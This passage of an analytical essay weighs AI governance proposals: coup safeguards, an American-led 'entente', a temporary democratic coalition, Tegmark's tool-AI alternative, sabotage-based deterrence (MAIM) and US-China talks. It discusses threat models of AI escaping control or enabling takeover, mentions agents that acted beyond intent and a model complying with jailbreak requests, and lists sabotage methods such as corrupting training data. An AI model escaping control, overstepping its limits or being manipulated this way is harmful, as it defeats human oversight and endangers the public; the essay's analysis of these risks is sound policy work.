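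Multi-party authorisation would require more than one person to approve important actions. South Korean law already required the cabinet to deliberate on martial law and the prime minister to countersign it, but Yoon skipped both steps and the law did not stop the troops from moving. Autonomous weapons could have a technical lock that enforced such a rule, but the choice of the second person would be crucial. The defence minister would have approved, since he was part of the plan, while the Assembly's speaker would almost certainly have refused to let troops into the building.

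This safeguard has the most obvious military drawback, since North Korean artillery can reach Seoul and a second approval could delay the response, as it could with nuclear weapons. Governments could make an exception for foreign attacks, but the drone case shows how a president might try to provoke such an attack. A narrower rule that required outside approval only for using force inside the country would avoid most of this drawback.

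Forethought wants whistleblowers in national security jobs to be able to speak to Congress without punishment. In South Korea, at least two senior officials heard Yoon talk about martial law in the spring of 2024 and opposed it, but neither warned the Assembly publicly. When opposition politicians claimed in September that he was planning it, his office called the claim groundless. His office would have found testimony from an insider much harder to dismiss.

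Officials spoke out after the attempt. On December 6, between Yoon's declaration and his impeachment, the deputy intelligence director told lawmakers about the planned arrests. Some people will use a protected channel for whistleblowers to leak real secrets or make false accusations, so the channel needs a committee that can keep secrets and check what it hears. It also needs people inside the agency who know what is going on. An agency that had replaced most of its staff with AI would have few such people, so Forethought also proposes software that automatically reports suspicious AI behaviour to a court or a committee of the legislature.

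## Proposals that democracies should develop advanced AI first

Forethought's suggested safeguards against coups apply to a government that already has advanced AI. A separate debate is about which government should get it first. The three main proposals differ in who would hold the technology, whom they leave out and what would restrain the holder.

| Proposal | Who would hold the technology | Whom it leaves out | What would restrain the holder |
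|---|---|---|---|
| A lead for the United States and its allies | American companies and the US government | China and other autocracies | Mainly American law and elections |
| A temporary coalition of democracies | A joint project of several governments | Most of the world's people | The other members' votes, and an expiry date |
| Mutual restraint | Nobody, for as long as it lasted | Nobody in particular | Inspections, or the threat of sabotage by rivals |

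### The entente

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for an American-led effort in his essays *Situational Awareness* (2024). *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. He hoped that the American constitution would restrain the winner.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar plan in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente". Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who opposes the plan, quotes its main passage in *The Hopium Wars*. The plan has four steps:

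1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, develops AI quickly and keeps chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.
2. It uses AI to gain military superiority.
3. It offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.
4. More countries join, until the remaining adversaries are better off accepting the same offer than competing.

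In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that an autocracy must not develop advanced AI first, because AI would free an autocrat, or someone planning a coup, from relying on people who might refuse orders. He adds that a small lead could become permanent, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the countries that fell behind, since AI might locate their submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Even if several powers kept pace with one another, each could use AI to repress its own people.

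He also argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He therefore considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda never acceptable. He sees fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy as harder cases, because democracies may need them for defence. His main fear is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button" of a drone army, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee such weapons.

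These limits mostly protect a democracy's own citizens. Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside, and foreigners would have little say in how they did it. He also wants the world to treat the worst uses of AI surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. That might protect foreigners in principle, but no court could easily enforce it against a coalition with overwhelming military power.

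A dispute over Amodei's limits began within weeks of his essay, when the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's contract terms. He had written there that he would support a law against such abuses, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, but Congress has passed neither.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, applies this strategy to competition with China. It concentrates on chips. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet American models were probably only several months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic recognises the talent of Chinese researchers but thinks two workarounds have kept their companies close:

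- Chinese companies get banned American chips through smugglers, or rent them in data centres in Southeast Asia, which current export rules do not prevent. In one case, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- They also use distillation, in which a company collects huge numbers of answers from a rival's model, often through fake accounts, and trains its own model on them.

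The paper then describes two possible situations in 2028, which it offers as illustrations.

| | Commanding lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| American models are ahead by | 12 to 24 months, and the gap is growing | A few months |
| Policy since 2026 | Governments have closed the loopholes | Smuggling, overseas access and distillation continue |
| World market | American AI dominates outside a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese AI spreads quickly |
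| Result | Democracies set the rules and have more influence over Beijing | China's military and hackers have AI nearly as good as America's |

Neither scenario includes an American government that uses a commanding lead against its own people or allies, although Amodei had warned of abuses by democracies four months earlier. In the first scenario, every leading AI company is American. Anthropic recommends closing the chip loopholes, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI. None of these three measures would give an ally a vote or limit what the US government may do with its lead. Allies would still have some influence, because the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

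Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice. Chinese companies offer cheaper alternatives to its models, and distillation copies its product. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in June 2026.

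Anthropic's stake in this argument doesn't make the argument wrong. In its February 2025 statement, *Paris AI Summit*, the company already wanted democracies to keep the lead in AI, and it later put its Pentagon business at risk rather than drop its last two restrictions. But its stake is a good reason to want independent evidence for the claims that help it most, such as how much Chinese companies gain from distillation.

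### Whether a longer lead would make AI safer

Many people object that racing makes AI development less safe, because a developer that stops to test its systems may lose. Anthropic agrees that a close race is dangerous, but argues that democracies should respond by widening their lead. In the January essay, Amodei wrote that stopping AI development or slowing it substantially was untenable, since autocracies would continue. He argued that keeping chips from them for a few years, however, would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

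Nothing forces anyone to use the buffer this way. American companies also compete with one another, and a two-year lead over China would not make OpenAI wait for Anthropic. Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies in democracies, but he admits that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals. Without such rules, an American company might build superintelligence first but just as hastily, even if the US had a long lead.

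There is some evidence that Chinese companies are less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. In tests by a US government body, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests that used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This matters for misuse today but has little bearing on whether anyone could control superintelligence.

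China might also respond to the entente by racing harder. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post that quotes an article from the magazine Current Affairs, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look like aggression to another. The article also asks why the United States should fear a Chinese government that represses its own population, unless China threatens other countries. Amodei's reasoning about runaway leads partly answers this, because a government with no plans for conquest might still become able to dominate everyone. But Chinese officials can apply the same reasoning to an American lead.

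Anthropic expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States has a large advantage. The history of nuclear weapons gives this mixed support, because a large American lead was neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States was still well ahead, but they did not limit missile defences until 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal.

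### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark's objection would apply even if the entente worked as planned. He distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from the race to AGI, which he calls a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes. He expects developers to build AGI before anyone learns how to control it, so neither democracies nor dictators would be in control.

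He gives three main reasons. Progress towards AGI has been faster than most researchers predicted, while progress on controlling it has been slower. Companies mostly train their models not to say harmful things, which does not show what goals a model has. And the most capable systems combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, which makes them harder to understand than a single model.

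Tegmark proposes that countries develop "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with specific goals, such as designing medicines. Governments would set safety standards, as they do for drugs and aircraft. A developer of AGI would first have to show that the chance of losing control was extremely small, much as the builder of a nuclear reactor has to estimate the chance of a meltdown. Tegmark thinks each country would adopt such standards out of self-interest, and that the United States and China could then press other countries to follow.

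Supporters of the entente generally accept that AI might escape control, but they think the risk is lower than critics do. The size of that risk largely determines how much it matters who builds AGI first. If the chance of losing control is 90% whoever builds it, who gets there first matters in only the remaining 10% of outcomes, compared with 90% of outcomes if the chance is 10%. One reader of Tegmark's post suggested that Amodei worries more about permanent authoritarianism than about losing control, which would explain why the two men reach opposite conclusions.

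Tegmark's alternative also depends on cooperation. A country would be reluctant to follow its own standards if it expected a rival to ignore theirs, so self-interest might not be enough without some way to check that rivals comply. It is also hard to define which systems count as tool AI, because even present systems sometimes do things nobody intended, as Anthropic's agents did with their visa applications.

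### Forethought's interim coalition

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. If researchers can make AI follow particular goals, whoever runs the project will choose them. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and decide for itself whether to share power with others.

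Forethought argues that, if this could happen, several features of a project become more desirable:

- Governments should run it, rather than a company. Nobody designed corporate boards to hold political power, and a chief executive might outwit the board or simply ignore it. Governments have more legitimacy, and they would probably take over a successful private project anyway, but in haste.
- Several governments should share it, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.
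- Those governments should be democracies. Including every country would probably be unacceptable to the United States, which might then go it alone.
- The arrangement should be temporary, and the members should have to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years. By then they would have thought more about how to govern such a world, with AI to help them.
- Each country should have a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country might gain power by producing huge numbers of digital citizens.
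- Excluded countries should receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will not violate their sovereignty.

The note states that these are not all-things-considered recommendations, because it examines only one scenario. Forethought holds the conclusions weakly and describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications are.

The case for preferring government development over private development is not clear-cut. Forethought itself thinks a company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because a state has far more force and can monitor the company or seize it. A government project would face no stronger domestic power. If governments will end up controlling AGI anyway, it is sensible to plan for that. But if a government could supervise a company without taking it over, private development would keep an outside check that a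 public project lacks.

Sharing the project between governments would let each member resist the others, but it has a similar drawback. Forethought notes that a coalition would be more powerful than any single country and might include the whole chip supply chain. Fewer outsiders could then restrain it.

How well the members could restrain one another depends on how votes are divided, and Forethought does not propose specific shares. It rejects one vote per country, which would give a country of 3.4 million people about a hundred times the voting power per person of the United States. But weighting votes by population could leave one member in charge. Anthropic credits companies in five democracies with building the most advanced chips: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. About 60% of the people in those five countries live in the United States, so it could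 outvote the other four combined. Requiring a larger majority for important decisions would help.

Forethought's model for a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim rules in 1964 and replaced them in 1973. The United States held most of the votes at first and accepted a smaller share later. A country that controlled superintelligence would have much more to lose from renegotiating than the United States did, since Intelsat only ran a communications network. The other members might also have no way to make that country keep its promise to renegotiate.

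### Counting people in orders of magnitude

Forethought also argues that a coalition of democracies would capture most of the benefit of including everyone. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more.

This way of counting treats every tenfold increase as equally valuable, so replacing a dictator with a junta of ten (nine more people) would be worth as much as extending representation from 800 million people to eight billion (7.2 billion more). On a simple count of people, the conclusion reverses, because a hundred million people are 1.25% of humanity and nearly all the gain comes from including the rest.

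Forethought's reason for using orders of magnitude is moral diversity, the range of moral views that have some influence. Additional people do add less and less diversity. Suppose that 1% of humanity holds a certain moral view. If *n* people are chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them holds it is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of people hold a view, the chance that a randomly chosen group includes at least one of them is 1% for one person, 63% for a hundred and over 99.99% for a thousand. So most of the gain in diversity would come from going from one person to a thousand, and going from a thousand to a hundred million would add almost nothing. But the citizens of a few rich democracies are not a random sample of humanity, so a view that is common only outside the coalition would have little influence however many citizens the coalition had.

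Diversity is also only one reason to include people. If the aim is consent, the share of affected people who have a say matters more, and the coalition leaves out most of those affected. If the aim is to prevent abuse, the number of people who can refuse to cooperate matters. Voters would not take part in the project's decisions directly, so requiring ten governments to agree would raise the number of decision-makers from one to ten, not to a hundred million. Voters could still punish their own government later if they found out what it had done.

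Forethought replies that most beings who matter morally would have no representation in either case, because they are animals, digital minds or people not yet born. That may be true, but it is still just as important to include billions of people who are alive now and could speak for themselves.

Another argument is that including everyone in decisions about how to govern AGI might make authoritarianism more likely. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought it would be good for a strong leader or the army to run their country. In the countries most likely to join a coalition, only 31% did. This large difference is a fair reason to worry about a worldwide vote. But people who call strong-leader rule "good" may also approve of democracy, and supporting such rule in their own country doesn't mean they would vote for a world dictator. Nearly a third of respondents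 in the likely member countries gave the same answer, so a coalition would carry some of the same risk.

Excluded countries would have to rely on the promised benefits and assurances. Forethought thinks these are important because frightened countries might steal the technology, take shortcuts on safety or attack. But the assurances seem hard to make credible. Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment between states is strong enough when their survival is at stake, and a project with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promises with little risk of punishment.

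### When a democracy weakens its own checks

The entente and coalition proposals both assume that members will remain democracies. The United States, which would be the most important member of either, recently lost its rating as a liberal democracy. Amodei acknowledged in January that safeguards were eroding in some democracies. He compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs to fight disease but which can also attack the body.

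The usual reply is that the choice is between actual governments, and that the Chinese government has far fewer checks on its power than the American one. American voters can still remove a president's party from power, as they did in Congress in November 2026, and courts can still rule against the president. This is a reasonable argument for preferring an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker argument for helping any government gain a decisive strategic advantage, because election results and court rulings restrain a government only if it obeys them.

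A coalition offers better protection against authoritarian control, since several governments are unlikely to become authoritarian at once. But the other members could resist a government that did only if they had real control over the technology. If the computers and the AI models were all in the United States, a president could ignore a vote he had lost. The coalition would be safer if its members placed essential parts of the system in different countries and gave several of them the power to shut it down.

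### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the main assumptions of people who want to race to superintelligence make such a race extremely dangerous. These assumptions, which they grant, are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive.

- It could start a war. If superintelligence would make a country's nuclear deterrent useless, that country has reason to attack its rival's data centres before the project succeeds. The leader could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the danger, could not see the project, or thought they might win. Rivals who did not understand would not be racing in the first place. A project of this size would be hard to hide. And if the rivals thought they might win, the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety.
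- It could end with nobody in control. An advantage over every other military and AI system probably requires very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control.
- It could end democracy in the winning country. The few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier.

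People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. They illustrate it with payoffs like these, with a country's own payoff first and its rival's second:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
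| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Their printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, apparently by mistake, since holding back would then be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%.

But another example in the same paper gives a very different answer. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would be as bad as losing control. The United States would then choose to build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would hold back too.

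This example leaves out the risks of war and of a coup at home, which would make racing less attractive and reduce the confidence needed. Still, inspections that were adequate for the first set of numbers would be far from adequate for the second. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this would change if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed far less computing power. Such a project is also hard to separate from ordinary business, since American companies are pursuing superintelligence by improving the models they sell.

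### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also reject a race for dominance, but they have less faith in treaties. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The three argue that satellites could easily find the facility for such a programme, and that China would not wait quietly for the programme to succeed.

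They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to gain complete dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could respond in stages:

1. They spy on the developer's staff and communications.
2. They secretly sabotage the project, for example by corrupting its training data.
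3. They openly attack its data centres or power supply with cyberattacks.
4. They bomb the data centres or power plants.
5. They threaten other targets, which could lead to a wider war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is already the default, because data centres are hard to protect. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and would not stop hackers or disloyal employees. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that rivals do not attack ordinary commercial services.

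The strategy would restrain a government from outside even if its own legislature and courts had failed, which neither the entente nor a coalition of democracies can be relied on to do. But it gives the decision to the agencies that are hardest to hold accountable. Intelligence officers would judge how far a rival had progressed, and a few leaders would decide in secret whether to attack. They could easily be wrong, as the American false alarm of 1979 shows, and a training run is much harder to identify than a missile.

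Secret sabotage may also be a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail on their own, which would help to hide an attack. But an attack does not warn a government that fails to notice it, and a government may wrongly blame a rival for an ordinary technical fault. Sabotage might also delay a project without stopping it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran went on to enrich more uranium than before.

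### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started talks on AI but have not agreed to restrain AI development. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had promised a meeting by November.

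The US and Chinese governments described their agreement in slightly different words. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, and the Chinese one refers to an "AI Dialogue". The statements otherwise nearly match, and neither quoted passage mentions inspections or limits on what a country may build.

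US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the planned meeting between Trump and Xi in a November 10 speech, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders were to meet in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19. Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology. He also said the countries would keep competing and should have no illusions about their differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

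An incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American computers, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. A channel would also make deterrence by sabotage less dangerous by helping governments avoid misreading an attack, a risk that worries Hendrycks and colleagues. But it works only if officials will admit a failure. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and American agencies have hidden accidents of their own.

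The talks began when American models were probably less than a year ahead, so the United States did not need a very large lead to start them, but they do not test Anthropic's claim that such talks go best when the United States is far ahead. So far China has agreed only to talk and to share warnings. An agreement to limit development would require much more of both governments, and each would need a way to check what the other was building.
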